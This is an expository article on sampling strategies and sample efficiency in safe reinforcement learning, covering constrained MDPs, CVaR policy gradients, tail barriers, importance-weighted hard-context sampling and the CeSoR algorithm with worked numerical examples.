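# Sampling strategies and sample efficiency in safe reinforcement learning

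## Safe reinforcement learning and how its sample cost is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid doing too much harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it matters to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

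A trial-and-error learner needs trials that contain serious harm, which is usually rare. How many trials it needs depends on which ones it collects. The number also depends on what is counted, and this differs considerably between papers.

### Agents, episodes and policy gradients

For a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse, an episode is one run from the loading bay to a delivery or a crash. Each step is a transition: a state, an action, a reward, a cost (zero if nothing bad happens) and the next state. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. In current work it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and it gives a probability π_θ(a|s) to each action a in state s.

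The return R of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Many papers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Both the policy and the warehouse involve chance, so the return varies from episode to episode, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises its average, J(θ) = E[R].

The robot does not know how the warehouse works and so cannot calculate J. It can run N episodes and estimate how a small change in θ would raise J. That estimate is the policy gradient:

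∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

The inner sum is the direction in which to move θ to make the actions of episode i more probable. The factor in front measures how far that episode's return lay above or below a baseline b, so the update makes the episode's actions more probable if the return was above b and less probable if it was below. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, point out that b can be any constant in this ordinary case. The formula contains no description of the warehouse, so the robot can use it without knowing the physics. The estimate is noisy because it is an average over random runs, and it is good only if N is large enough for the events that matter to turn up. Each update changes the policy, and the simplest algorithms then discard the old episodes and collect N more.

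### Two ways to write down safety

The most common formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It gives each step a cost c as well as a reward, and asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where a person chooses the limit d. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. If the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small, a linear program finds the best policy, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain. No episodes are necessary at all in that case. The sample cost of safe reinforcement learning is the price of not knowing the probabilities.

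Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for keeping the cost separate from the reward, because a designer who subtracts a penalty from the reward cannot tell before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. With a separate cost, an engineer can directly state a limit such as "at most one collision in a thousand runs". To express this limit in a CMDP, the designer sets the cost to 1 on entering a failure state and 0 everywhere else. If costs are not discounted and the episode ends at failure, the expected cost is the probability of failure.

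An average can hide bad outcomes, though, whether it is of returns or costs. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, leaving aside a small term that both share. The first policy's worst outcome is 44, while the second earns 310 every time. One response is to judge a policy only by its worst possible outcome, but García and Fernández report that a learning algorithm built on this criterion showed extreme pessimism in a simple test with a cliff.

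Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the average and the worst case. At level α it is the mean return of the worst fraction α of episodes. Tamar and colleagues write it as

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ ν_α],

where ν_α is the α-quantile, the return that a fraction α of episodes fail to exceed. (This form assumes a continuous return. If many episodes tie at the quantile, CVaR counts just enough of them to make up the fraction α.) At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. For costs the direction flips, and CVaR is the mean of the highest fraction α.

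Suppose the warehouse sets a limit of d = 1 on expected cost per episode, without discounting. A careful policy scrapes a shelf on every run, at a cost of 0.9. A fast policy does no damage in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the remaining run it hits a worker, at a cost of 900. Both have an expected cost of 0.9, so both satisfy the limit, and a CMDP solver will prefer the fast one if it delivers more parcels. The CVaR of the cost separates them:

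| | Careful policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CVaR of cost, worst 1% of episodes | 0.9 | 90 |
| CVaR of cost, worst 0.1% of episodes | 0.9 | 900 |

Some methods maximise the CVaR of the return, while others keep the CMDP's separate cost and limit its CVaR. Ray and colleagues object to the first approach as a safety criterion because a risk measure on the return mixes task performance with safety in one number, but this objection does not apply to the second. In both cases, CVaR is harder to optimise than an average because a standard CVaR policy-gradient update learns only from the worst fraction α of its episodes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) is one attempt to reduce the number of samples needed.

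### Why rare harm is expensive to learn about

The fast policy fails with probability p = 0.001. The chance that n episodes go by without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so to see at least one failure with 95% probability the agent needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

episodes, which comes to 2,995. A batch of 100 episodes contains no failure about nine times in ten, and an update from such a batch treats the fast policy as harmless.

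Observing one failure shows that a policy can fail but gives little information about how often it does. A failure rate estimated from n episodes has a relative standard error (the typical error as a share of the true rate p) of √((1 − p)/(pn)). Reducing this error to 20% takes 25(1 − p)/p episodes, or about 25,000 for the fast policy.

| Failure rate | Episodes to see one failure (95% probability) | Episodes to estimate the rate (20% relative standard error) | Expected failures during that estimate |
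|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2,475 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 24,975 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 249,975 | 25 |

The number of failures in the last column hardly changes because it depends on the precision of the estimate. When failures are rarer, the agent needs more failure-free episodes to reach that number. If a failure is a collision with a worker, reaching this precision by this method takes about 25 collisions, however safe the policy is.

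Learning also takes more samples than estimation, since the agent has to know which of two policies is safer. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 takes roughly 47,000 episodes of each policy, using a conventional 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent that updates its policy hundreds of times cannot run that many episodes for every update.

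These figures assume that each episode yields only a yes or no, and that each kind of episode occurs as often as it would in ordinary operation. Much of the research on sampling tries to relax one of these two assumptions. A robot that records its distance to the nearest person learns something from every near miss. A robot that trains in a crowded aisle meets more failures per episode, although it must then correct for the aisle not usually being crowded.

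### What papers count

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists "How much training data is required to find a safe policy?" among five basic problems of the field and notes that few studies had worked on it. The question is hard to answer partly because training data has no single unit.

Theoretical papers often count episodes, while experimental papers usually count transitions. A thousand episodes of 500 steps contain 500,000 transitions, but episode length can change during training. If a crash ends the episode, an untrained agent produces very short episodes, so a method can use few transitions while crashing often. Updates are counted separately. An agent that uses 50 episodes per update makes 20 updates in those thousand episodes, whereas an agent that stores its transitions and learns from one batch of them after every step makes 500,000. Simulated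 steps, whether in a hand-built simulator or a learned model, use no real experience and hurt nobody, but they take computation, so a method can cut real transitions by a factor of ten and still take longer to run.

For people near a robot, violations during training matter most. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting three results: the return of the final policy, whether that policy meets its constraint, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step throughout training. They insist that the cost rate cover all the agent's actual experience, not just separate test runs. Because the cost rate is an average, it ranks methods by total harm only if they all train for the same number of steps. A slow learner can have a lower rate but a higher total cost. For example, a method that trains for 10 million steps at a cost of 0.01 per step accumulates 100,000 units of cost, while one that trains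 for 1 million steps at 0.05 accumulates 50,000.

A robot that spends 40 steps in a forbidden zone has committed either one violation or 40, depending on how "violation" is defined. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number therefore also limits the probability, though this is somewhat conservative.

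### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

The "and/or" in García and Fernández's definition allows two standards of safety. A method is safe at convergence if the final policy meets the constraint, regardless of how many collisions occurred during training. It is safe during learning if the policy used in every training episode also meets the constraint. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, illustrates the stronger standard with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

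Most well-known algorithms do not guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues tabulate the theoretical guarantees of published methods, including eighteen online methods for the standard expected-cost constraint. Of these, twelve have no safety guarantee, five have one only after convergence, and one has a guarantee during training as well. Guarantees during training are more common for a much stricter constraint, under which the cost of every step must stay below a threshold with probability one. Seven of the eight methods in that group have one. Wachi and colleagues note that such strict constraints usually reduce reward.

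A safety guarantee during learning can still allow many failures if its constraint is loose or training is long. If every training policy has a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per episode, 25,000 training episodes can contain 25 failures on average without violating the constraint. Offline learning trains on a fixed set of recorded transitions, so it causes no new violations during training, but its violation count leaves out any harm caused while collecting those recordings.

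Theoretical results also differ in how the agent gets to a state. Some assume a generative model, which is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state. Others assume online episodes, in which the agent begins at a starting state and can reach other states only through its own actions. Suppose the robot reaches a wet corner at speed in one run out of 200. Collecting 100 samples of what happens there takes 100 calls to a generative model but about 20,000 online episodes, unless the robot learns to reach that state more often. A bound on sample complexity (the number of samples that suffices to find a good policy) from the first setting therefore may not hold in the second. Learning on a real machine can be harder still because, as Wachi and colleagues observe, an agent often cannot recover on its own from a catastrophic action.

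### Where savings could come from

García and Fernández argue that random exploration wastes much of its time in irrelevant regions and can lead the agent into damage or injury. Sampling strategies can improve on it in four ways. The designer can change the training conditions, for example by giving a robot heavier traffic or a wetter floor than it will normally meet. The agent can change which actions it tries, favouring those it knows least about or avoiding those it cannot yet show to be safe. It can vary the number of episodes used for each update. It can also choose which stored transitions to replay.

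Other methods improve sample efficiency without changing how episodes are chosen. A better update rule lets the agent learn more from the same batch. Reusing old data lets each transition contribute to many updates. A learned model of the environment generates simulated transitions to use in place of real ones. Prior knowledge, from demonstrations or earlier tasks, gives the agent a better start than random behaviour.

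The two groups overlap. García and Fernández sort safe methods into those that change the optimisation criterion and those that change exploration, but they concede that the first kind changes exploration as well. Changing the update rule also changes exploration, because the updated policy collects the next batch. When an experiment swaps one update rule for another and needs fewer episodes, the data has usually changed too. Determining which change reduced the number of episodes requires a comparison on identical episodes.

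## Why learning from the worst episodes is slow

At level α = 0.05, the standard CVaR update uses only the worst 5% of episodes. The update can also become exactly zero while the policy is still poor, and the agent then stops learning, however many more episodes it runs.

### The standard update

The usual CVaR policy gradient comes from Tamar and colleagues, who call it GCVaR. One update has four steps:

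1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the return Rᵢ of each.
2. Sort the returns from lowest to highest. The one in position αN (rounded up) is the estimate q̂ of the α-quantile.
3. Discard every episode whose return is above q̂.
4. Weight each remaining episode by Rᵢ − q̂, and move the policy parameters θ in the direction

(1/αN) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − q̂) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ), where i runs over the remaining episodes.

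With N = 400 and α = 0.05, the tail contains 20 episodes, but only 19 contribute to the update, because the 20th lies exactly at q̂ and has weight zero. The 380 episodes outside the tail only help to locate the quantile.

The formula resembles the ordinary policy gradient, with q̂ in place of the baseline b. But Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive for the episodes that count, so they can only make their own actions less probable. The agent learns directly which actions to avoid, and good actions become more probable only as a result.

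The baseline also has to be the quantile. For a return with probability density f(z; θ) and α-quantile ν, CVaR is (1/α) ∫ z f(z; θ) dz, taken over all z up to ν. A small change in θ shifts probability within this range and also moves ν. The range must still contain probability α afterwards, so the movement of ν has to offset the shift exactly. Substituting one for the other gives

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (z − ν) ∇f(z; θ) dz,

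and the subtraction of ν comes from the moving boundary. Tamar and colleagues illustrate what happens without it, using a normally distributed return with mean θ and variance 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by one raises every return by one, so the true gradient is 1. Without the subtraction, the estimate averages 1 − 0.8θ, which has the wrong sign once θ exceeds about 1.25. (Their appendix has the opposite sign on θ, which does not affect the point.)

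The gradient estimate is biased because q̂ comes from the same N episodes. Tamar and colleagues show that this bias is at most of order 1/√N. For small α, variance is the greater concern.

### How much precision the discarded episodes cost

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much better the estimate would be if every episode came from the tail. Write the contribution of one episode τ as

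H(τ) = (1/α) (R(τ) − q) ∇ log π_θ(τ) if R(τ) ≤ q, and 0 otherwise,

where q is the true quantile and ∇ log π_θ(τ) is short for the sum over the episode's steps. Under ordinary sampling, the average of H over N episodes has mean g, the true CVaR gradient, and variance (E[H²] − g²)/N. (The gradient has one component per parameter, and the argument applies to each separately.)

Suppose that a sampler could draw episodes only from the tail, in their original proportions. Each tail episode would be 1/α times as likely as before. Its importance weight, the ratio of its original probability to its new one, would therefore be α, the same for every episode. Two things follow for the weighted contribution αH:

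- Its mean is still g, because the factor α cancels the factor 1/α in the sampling probability.
- Its mean square is α² · (1/α) · E[H²] = αE[H²], because squaring the weight leaves one factor of α over.

The variance is now (αE[H²] − g²)/N. Because α is at most 1, this is at most α(E[H²] − g²)/N, which is α times the original variance. At α = 0.05, 400 tail episodes give an estimate at least as precise as 8,000 ordinary ones. In this sense, the standard update loses a factor of 1/α in sample efficiency.

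The result assumes that the error in estimating q is negligible. This is a strong assumption, because sampling only from the tail requires knowing where the tail begins, and that boundary moves whenever the policy changes. If the sampler sets the boundary too low, it never produces some episodes that belong in the tail, and no finite importance weight can make up for them. A return is also known only once the episode is over, so a sampler can at best choose conditions under which low returns are likely, as the cross-entropy sampler of Greenberg and colleagues does. Greenberg and colleagues expect the actual gain to be smaller than 1/α.

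In an experiment on Tetris, Tamar and colleagues set α = 0.01 and N = 200, so the tail of each batch held two games, one of which had weight zero. When they altered the simulator to produce bad games more often and corrected for this with importance weights, the policy converged more than twice as fast. Under the proposition, variance could fall a hundredfold, but convergence need not speed up by the same factor.

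### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues designed a small test problem, the Guarded Maze, in which the difference between average return and CVaR is easy to calculate. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter of an 8-by-8 maze and moves up, down, left or right, with some random error in each move. It earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to a maximum of 32. An episode ends at the target or after 160 steps. The shortest path crosses a guarded zone, which a longer path avoids. In 20% of episodes a guard is present in the zone and takes a random number of points from the agent, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. The agent observes only its own position, so it cannot tell in advance whether there is a guard.

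An agent that crosses loses an average of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points. It would lose more than this from the extra steps on the longer path, so an agent that maximises average return should cross.

For CVaR at level 0.05, what matters is the costliest 5% of crossings. The probability that a crossing costs more than x is 0.2 · exp(−x/32), which equals 0.05 at x = 32 ln 4, or about 44. An exponential payment that exceeds some threshold exceeds it by 32 on average, whatever the threshold. The mean cost of the worst 5% of crossings is therefore

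32 ln 4 + 32 = 32(ln 4 + 1) ≈ 76.

The table compares the possible strategies, assuming for simplicity that the short path always takes s steps and the long path always takes l.

| Strategy | Average return | Mean return of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Short path through the guarded zone | 9.6 − s | −60.4 − s |
| Long path | 16 − l | 16 − l |
| Wandering until time runs out, away from the guard | −32 | −32 |

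Step costs stop at 32, so the long path never returns less than −16 and clearly has the best CVaR of the three. Wandering also has a much better CVaR than the short path, so an agent can greatly improve its CVaR by learning only to avoid the guard, even if it never reaches the target.

### When the worst episodes are all alike

Early in training, some episodes cross the guarded zone, some wander, and a few take the long path. In most of the 20 worst episodes out of 400, the guard charges a large payment, so the update makes crossings less likely. As crossings become rare, the 20th-lowest return settles at −32. Every episode that returns −32 then has weight zero, and only the few remaining episodes with guard payments contribute to the gradient. Once those are gone, all the weights and the gradient are zero. The long-path episodes don't contribute because they return at least −16, and the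 update discards them as long as 20 others in the batch return −32.

Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the lowest fraction β of its returns are all equal. When β is greater than α, the CVaR gradient is exactly zero. In their maze runs, up to 90% of episodes returned −32. A slightly better policy might lower that share to 89%, but the worst 5% would still all return −32, so CVaR would not change. They call this failure "blindness to success", in which good episodes occur but never enter the update.

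Their Theorem 1 bounds the chance of escape. If the policy has a β-tail barrier with β > α, the probability that a good episode enters any of the next n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

An episode with a return above the barrier enters the update only if it is among the worst fraction α of its batch. This requires fewer than αN of the N episodes to be at the barrier, but the expected number is at least βN. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample proportion strays far from its true value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2N(β − α)²) for one batch. Otherwise, the gradient is zero and the policy does not change, so the next batch comes from the same distribution and the same bound applies. Summing the bound over n batches multiplies it by n.

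For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, a batch contains 100 episodes at the barrier on average, and escape requires fewer than 20. The exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32, and exp(−32) is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the probability of escape over a million updates is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

In practice an optimiser may carry momentum from earlier gradients, so the policy can drift for a while after the gradient reaches zero. Greenberg and colleagues found that this drift did not free the agent in the maze, because the momentum came from updates that had favoured wandering.

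Collecting more episodes per update makes escape less likely, because the batch size N appears in the exponent with a negative sign. The next table gives the probability of escape for a single batch when exactly a quarter of the policy's episodes are at the barrier and α = 0.05. The exact figures come from the binomial distribution.

| Batch size N | Episodes allowed at the barrier | Limit from the theorem | Exact probability |
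|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | at most 1 | 0.04 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | at most 4 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 400 | at most 19 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁷ |

The true gradient at a barrier is zero, and a larger batch only estimates that zero more accurately. A small batch escapes only when sampling error misplaces q̂. Small batches are not a dependable remedy, because an escape gives the policy just one noisy update and small batches make the variance problem worse. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, the standard update used 20 episodes per batch at α = 0.1 and still failed on a modified version of the maze, again because the tail was flat.

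How often barriers arise outside this maze depends on the rewards. Tamar and colleagues assume a continuous return, so exact ties have probability zero. They call discrete rewards "of little importance in practice", because one could add arbitrarily small random noise to the return, and they had no trouble with discrete rewards in Tetris. But noise too small to matter to the objective restores only a very small gradient, since each weight Rᵢ − q̂ at the barrier is then no larger than the noise. Some optimisers rescale small gradients and might magnify this one. The Tetris agent may instead have avoided barriers because it began from a partly trained policy and because long games with scores of 1, 4, 8 or 16 per clearance have many possible totals, so the worst 5% are unlikely to tie.

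Ties are much more likely when an untrained agent gets no reward until it succeeds. In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) sampled the returns of a random policy in another variant of the maze and found the same flat tail, made up of episodes that reached neither the goal nor the risky square.

A yes-or-no safety cost has this problem too. Suppose the warehouse robot has a cost of 1 in any episode with a collision and 0 otherwise, and that it collides with probability p. The CVaR of its cost is p/α when p is below α and 1 otherwise. A new robot that collides in 30% of its episodes could reduce this to 10% without changing its CVaR at level 0.05, so the gradient provides no signal for making that improvement. If the cost rose with the speed of impact, the two collision rates would give different CVaRs.

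### Methods that learn the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of returns that follows each action in each state, while ordinary methods estimate only the mean. CVaR is easy to calculate from this estimate, and every transition can help improve it. In their usual risk-averse form, however, distributional methods still have difficulties similar to the two problems already described.

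Many of these algorithms learn quantiles by regression. To learn the 5% quantile, the algorithm raises its estimate by 0.05 of a step when a sampled return is above it, and lowers it by 0.95 of a step when the return is below. The estimate settles where 5% of returns fall below it. Each good episode therefore has one nineteenth of the weight of a bad one. Greenberg and colleagues argue that this, too, reduces the effective number of samples.

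Choosing actions is also difficult. The simplest rule is to take, in each state, the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR, but Luo and colleagues cite counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which this rule fails to find the policy with the best CVaR for the whole episode. The rule considers the worst 5% of outcomes from every state, although the share that belongs to the worst 5% for the whole episode depends on the rewards so far. After heavy early losses, almost any outcome belongs to that overall tail, while after a good start perhaps none does. Lim and Malik's alternative also keeps track of the reward accumulated so far. If a unique optimal policy exists, it is a fixed point of their rule, but according to Luo and colleagues the rule's behaviour away from that point is generally unknown.

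Learning a distribution can avoid this waste of data. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* explains that the problem of maximising a single quantile, unlike that of maximising CVaR, can be broken down step by step, so each transition can update the estimates at every quantile level.

It is less certain that distributional methods also suffer from blindness to success, because Theorem 1 covers only policy gradients. Greenberg and colleagues tested two risk-averse versions of one distributional algorithm, QR-DQN, on the Guarded Maze, and neither achieved a better CVaR than the standard policy gradient. One algorithm on one maze is weak evidence for a general rule, but they also give a reason to expect the same failure elsewhere. Both kinds of method use the policy's lowest returns to improve it, and a return can be low because the conditions were hard or because the agent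 acted badly. In the maze, an agent that wanders throughout an episode gets a low return whether or not a guard is present, so its worst episodes contain little information about how to act when there is one.

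## Training on harder conditions

A wandering agent rarely learns anything about the guard, but a designer who controls the maze can decide how often the guard appears. The context of an episode is the set of conditions the designer can control. In the maze, these are whether a guard is present and how much the guard would charge. For the warehouse robot, they might be the traffic and the wetness of the floor. Choosing hard contexts more often gives the agent more of the episodes that a risk-averse update needs. The final policy still has to work under ordinary conditions, so the update must correct for the oversampling of hard contexts.

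### Raising the guard's probability

The guard is present in 20% of ordinary episodes. Suppose the designer raises this to 60%. A batch of 400 episodes then contains 240 with a guard on average, up from 80. The importance weight is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for an episode with a guard and 0.8/0.4 = 2 for one without. After weighting, the 240 guard episodes count as 80 and the other 160 count as 320, which restores the ordinary 20% share.

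The weights leave the mean of the CVaR gradient estimate unchanged, as they did for a sampler restricted to the tail. If H is an episode's contribution, P₀ its ordinary probability and P₁ its new one, the mean square becomes Σ P₀ · (P₀/P₁) · H², so each squared contribution is multiplied by the episode's weight, P₀/P₁. If only guard episodes reach the tail, that weight is always 1/3, and 400 episodes are worth at least 1,200 ordinary ones. If the guard has no influence on which episodes reach the tail, a fifth of the tail has weight 1/3 and the rest has weight 2, so the average weight is 1.67 and the same 400 episodes are worth only about 240 ordinary ones.

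| Guard's probability in training | Weight with guard | Weight without guard | Worth of 400 episodes if only guard episodes reach the tail | Worth if the guard makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 800 | 343 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 2 | 1,200 | 240 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 8 | 1,800 | 62 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 80 | 1,980 | 6 |

These figures assume the mean gradient is small compared with its spread. The guard is already present in a fifth of ordinary episodes, so the gain can't exceed a factor of five, but the possible loss has no limit. A moderate shift therefore gets most of the benefit with much less risk.

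A designer could also leave out the weights, but this changes the objective. An agent that crosses the guarded zone would lose 0.6 × 32 = 19.2 points on average during training, compared with 6.4 under ordinary conditions, so an agent that maximises average return would accept a detour three times as long. For a policy that always crosses, an unweighted CVaR at level 0.05 is the ordinary CVaR at level 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The mean loss to the guard in that tail is about 112 points, compared with 76 at the intended level. Some designers may want this extra caution, but they should choose it deliberately.

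The weights will also be wrong if the designer misjudges ordinary conditions. If the guard is present in 10% of episodes but the designer assumes 20%, the weights train the agent for a maze where the guard appears twice as often as in the real one.

Harder conditions reduce the number of episodes needed to estimate a failure rate far more than they reduce the number of accidents. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% takes about 25,000 ordinary episodes, which contain about 25 failures. Suppose harder conditions raise the rate to 1 in 10 and all failures have the same weight. The estimate then takes only 225 episodes, but they still contain 22 or 23 failures. This hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real warehouse floor about the same number of collisions would happen in a much shorter time.

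### An early version for CVaR

Tamar and colleagues describe an importance-sampled CVaR gradient in the supplement to their paper, and this is the method behind the faster convergence in Tetris. They change the randomness at every step of the episode. If the ordinary simulator moves from state s to state s′ with probability f(s′|s, a), the modified simulator uses a probability proportional to

f(s′|s, a) · exp(−ω V(s′)),

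where V(s′) is an estimate of the future return from s′. States with poor prospects become more likely, and the parameter ω sets how strongly. The idea reverses ordinary action selection, in which an agent prefers actions that lead to states of high value.

Tamar and colleagues choose ω by running episodes in the ordinary simulator and finding the value that minimises the estimated variance. The quantile also needs a correction, so the algorithm sorts the returns from lowest to highest, adds up their weights until the sum reaches αN, and uses the return at that point as the estimated quantile.

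Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that this method needs a simulator of the modified problem, though they expect this to be easy in the many applications where a simulator already exists. Calculating the weights also requires the ratio of the ordinary transition probability to the modified one, so the designer must be able to compute both probabilities.

The larger difficulty is that an episode's weight is the product of these ratios over all its steps. Suppose the ratios are independent, with mean 1 and mean square 1.01 under the modified simulator. The mean square of the product is then 2.7 over 100 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, the longest game that Tamar and colleagues allowed in Tetris. For estimating a quantity unrelated to the weights, a batch of 200 such games would be worth less than one ordinary game. A well-chosen ω does better in the tail, because the episodes that matter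 there tend to have small weights, but small errors in choosing ω accumulate over a long episode.

### How CeSoR works

Greenberg and colleagues avoid a ratio at every step by changing only the context. Their algorithm, CeSoR (short for Cross-entropy Soft-Risk optimisation), combines a sampler that learns which contexts are hard with an update that becomes risk-averse gradually. It works on top of an existing risk-averse policy gradient. One update goes as follows:

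1. Draw some contexts from the ordinary distribution (the reference batch) and the others from the sampler's current distribution (the shifted batch).
2. Give every reference episode a weight of 1. Give every shifted episode the ratio of its context's ordinary probability to its current one.
3. Run the policy in all these contexts and record the returns.
4. Estimate the α-quantile of the return from the reference batch, and select the episodes with low returns. If very few shifted episodes fall below this quantile, use a milder threshold so that the selection is not too small.
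5. Adjust the sampler to make the selected contexts more likely.
6. Calculate the risk level α′ for this update, which starts at 1 and falls to α.
7. Update the policy with the weighted episodes, using α′ in place of α.

The adjustment in step 5 is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events. The sampler draws contexts C from a distribution D_φ with adjustable parameters φ, and the method chooses the φ that maximises

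Σᵢ wᵢ log D_φ(Cᵢ)

over the selected episodes, where wᵢ is the weight of episode i. This brings D_φ as close as its form allows to the distribution of contexts that lead to low returns under ordinary conditions. For a guard who is either present or absent, the solution is simply the weighted share of selected episodes with a guard.

For example, suppose the sampler has a guard probability of 0.6 and selects 60 episodes, 50 with a guard and 10 without. The guard episodes have a total weight of 50/3 ≈ 16.7 and the others 20, so the new guard probability is 16.7/36.7, or about 0.45. Without the weights it would have been 0.83, mostly because the sampler had already made guards common.

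Repeated adjustment matters because the hard cases change as the policy learns. While the agent crosses the guarded zone, nearly all its worst episodes have a guard, so the sampler raises the guard's probability. Once the agent has learned the long path, the guard no longer affects it, and its worst returns come from unlucky starts or stray moves. Guards then appear in the selected episodes only as often as in the whole batch, so their weighted share is 0.2 and the sampler returns to ordinary conditions. If the sampler adjusts too slowly, the agent trains on contexts that are no longer informative, and the last column of the table above shows the drawback. The reference batch helps by giving an up-to-date quantile that does not depend on the sampler.

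CeSoR also clips the weights to between 1/5 and 5. Clipping stops a few episodes from dominating the update, but it introduces a bias towards caution. At a guard probability of 0.9, an episode without a guard should have a weight of 8, but clipping reduces it to 5. Episodes with a guard then make up 29% of the shifted batch's total weight instead of their ordinary 20%. The bias can be larger if the context is a sequence of random events, because the weight is again a product of ratios. A driving episode with three emergency brakes, each five times as likely as usual, should have a weight of roughly 1/125. Clipping raises this to 1/5, so the episode counts about 25 times too much.

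### The soft-risk schedule

The sampler changes which conditions the agent meets, while the schedule in steps 6 and 7 addresses blindness to success. At update m out of M, the risk level is

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(ρM)),

where ρ is the fraction of training during which the level falls. At α′ = 1 the update uses every episode, including the good ones. As α′ falls, the update gradually discards more of the good episodes.

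The schedule helps only if the policy improves quickly enough. Otherwise, training reaches a tail barrier, where the gradient is zero. Suppose that 90% of an untrained agent's episodes in the maze return −32. With α = 0.05, M = 250 and, for illustration, ρ = 0.8, the risk level α′ falls below 0.9 after about 21 updates. By then, the agent must have reduced its share of failed episodes to below 90%, and it must keep that share below α′ for the rest of the schedule. A slower schedule gives the agent more time to improve but leaves fewer updates at the intended risk level.

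### Three experiments

Greenberg and colleagues tested CeSoR on three simulated problems. On the Guarded Maze, with α = 0.05, they ran 250 updates of 400 episodes each, or 100,000 episodes in total. CeSoR learned to take the long path, while ordinary policy gradient learned to cross the guarded zone and the standard CVaR update learned to wander.

In the driving problem, the agent follows another car as closely as it can without hitting it. The leading car makes random manoeuvres, of which emergency braking is the rarest. The risk level was α = 0.01, so a batch of 400 ordinary episodes would contain just four tail episodes. After 500 updates, the CVaR of CeSoR's cost was 28% lower than that of the baselines. This result is more convincing than the maze result because the driving problem, unlike the maze, was not built to make the standard update fail.

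In the third problem, server allocation, the agent decides how many servers to keep running for incoming requests. Occasional surges in demand cause long delays if it keeps too few. CeSoR improved the CVaR here as well.

These experiments compare final policies after equal numbers of updates. CeSoR gets better tail performance from the same amount of training, but a 28% lower cost doesn't mean it needs 28% fewer episodes. In the maze, the standard update would not have matched CeSoR even with more training, so no finite ratio could describe the saving in episodes. CeSoR could also cause more total harm during training, because its sampler is designed to produce more emergency braking and more surges.

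### Separating the sampler from the schedule

Because CeSoR changes both the data and the update, Greenberg and colleagues also ran the maze with each component by itself.

| Sampler | Schedule | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | To wander away from the guard |
| Yes | No | Still blind to success |
| No | Yes | The risky short path |
| Yes | Yes | The long path |

The sampler alone can produce more guard episodes, but the update at α = 0.05 still discards the episodes that reach the target.

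The schedule alone teaches the agent to reach the target, but by the wrong route. Suppose the long path takes 12 more steps than the short one. For a risk level α′ of at least 0.2, all the guard's payments fall within the worst fraction α′ of crossings, so the mean payment over those crossings is 6.4/α′. This exceeds 12 only when α′ is below 0.53. On the example schedule, roughly the first 98 updates therefore favour the short path. By then the agent may almost never try the long path, and a policy gradient cannot reinforce actions that the agent does not take.

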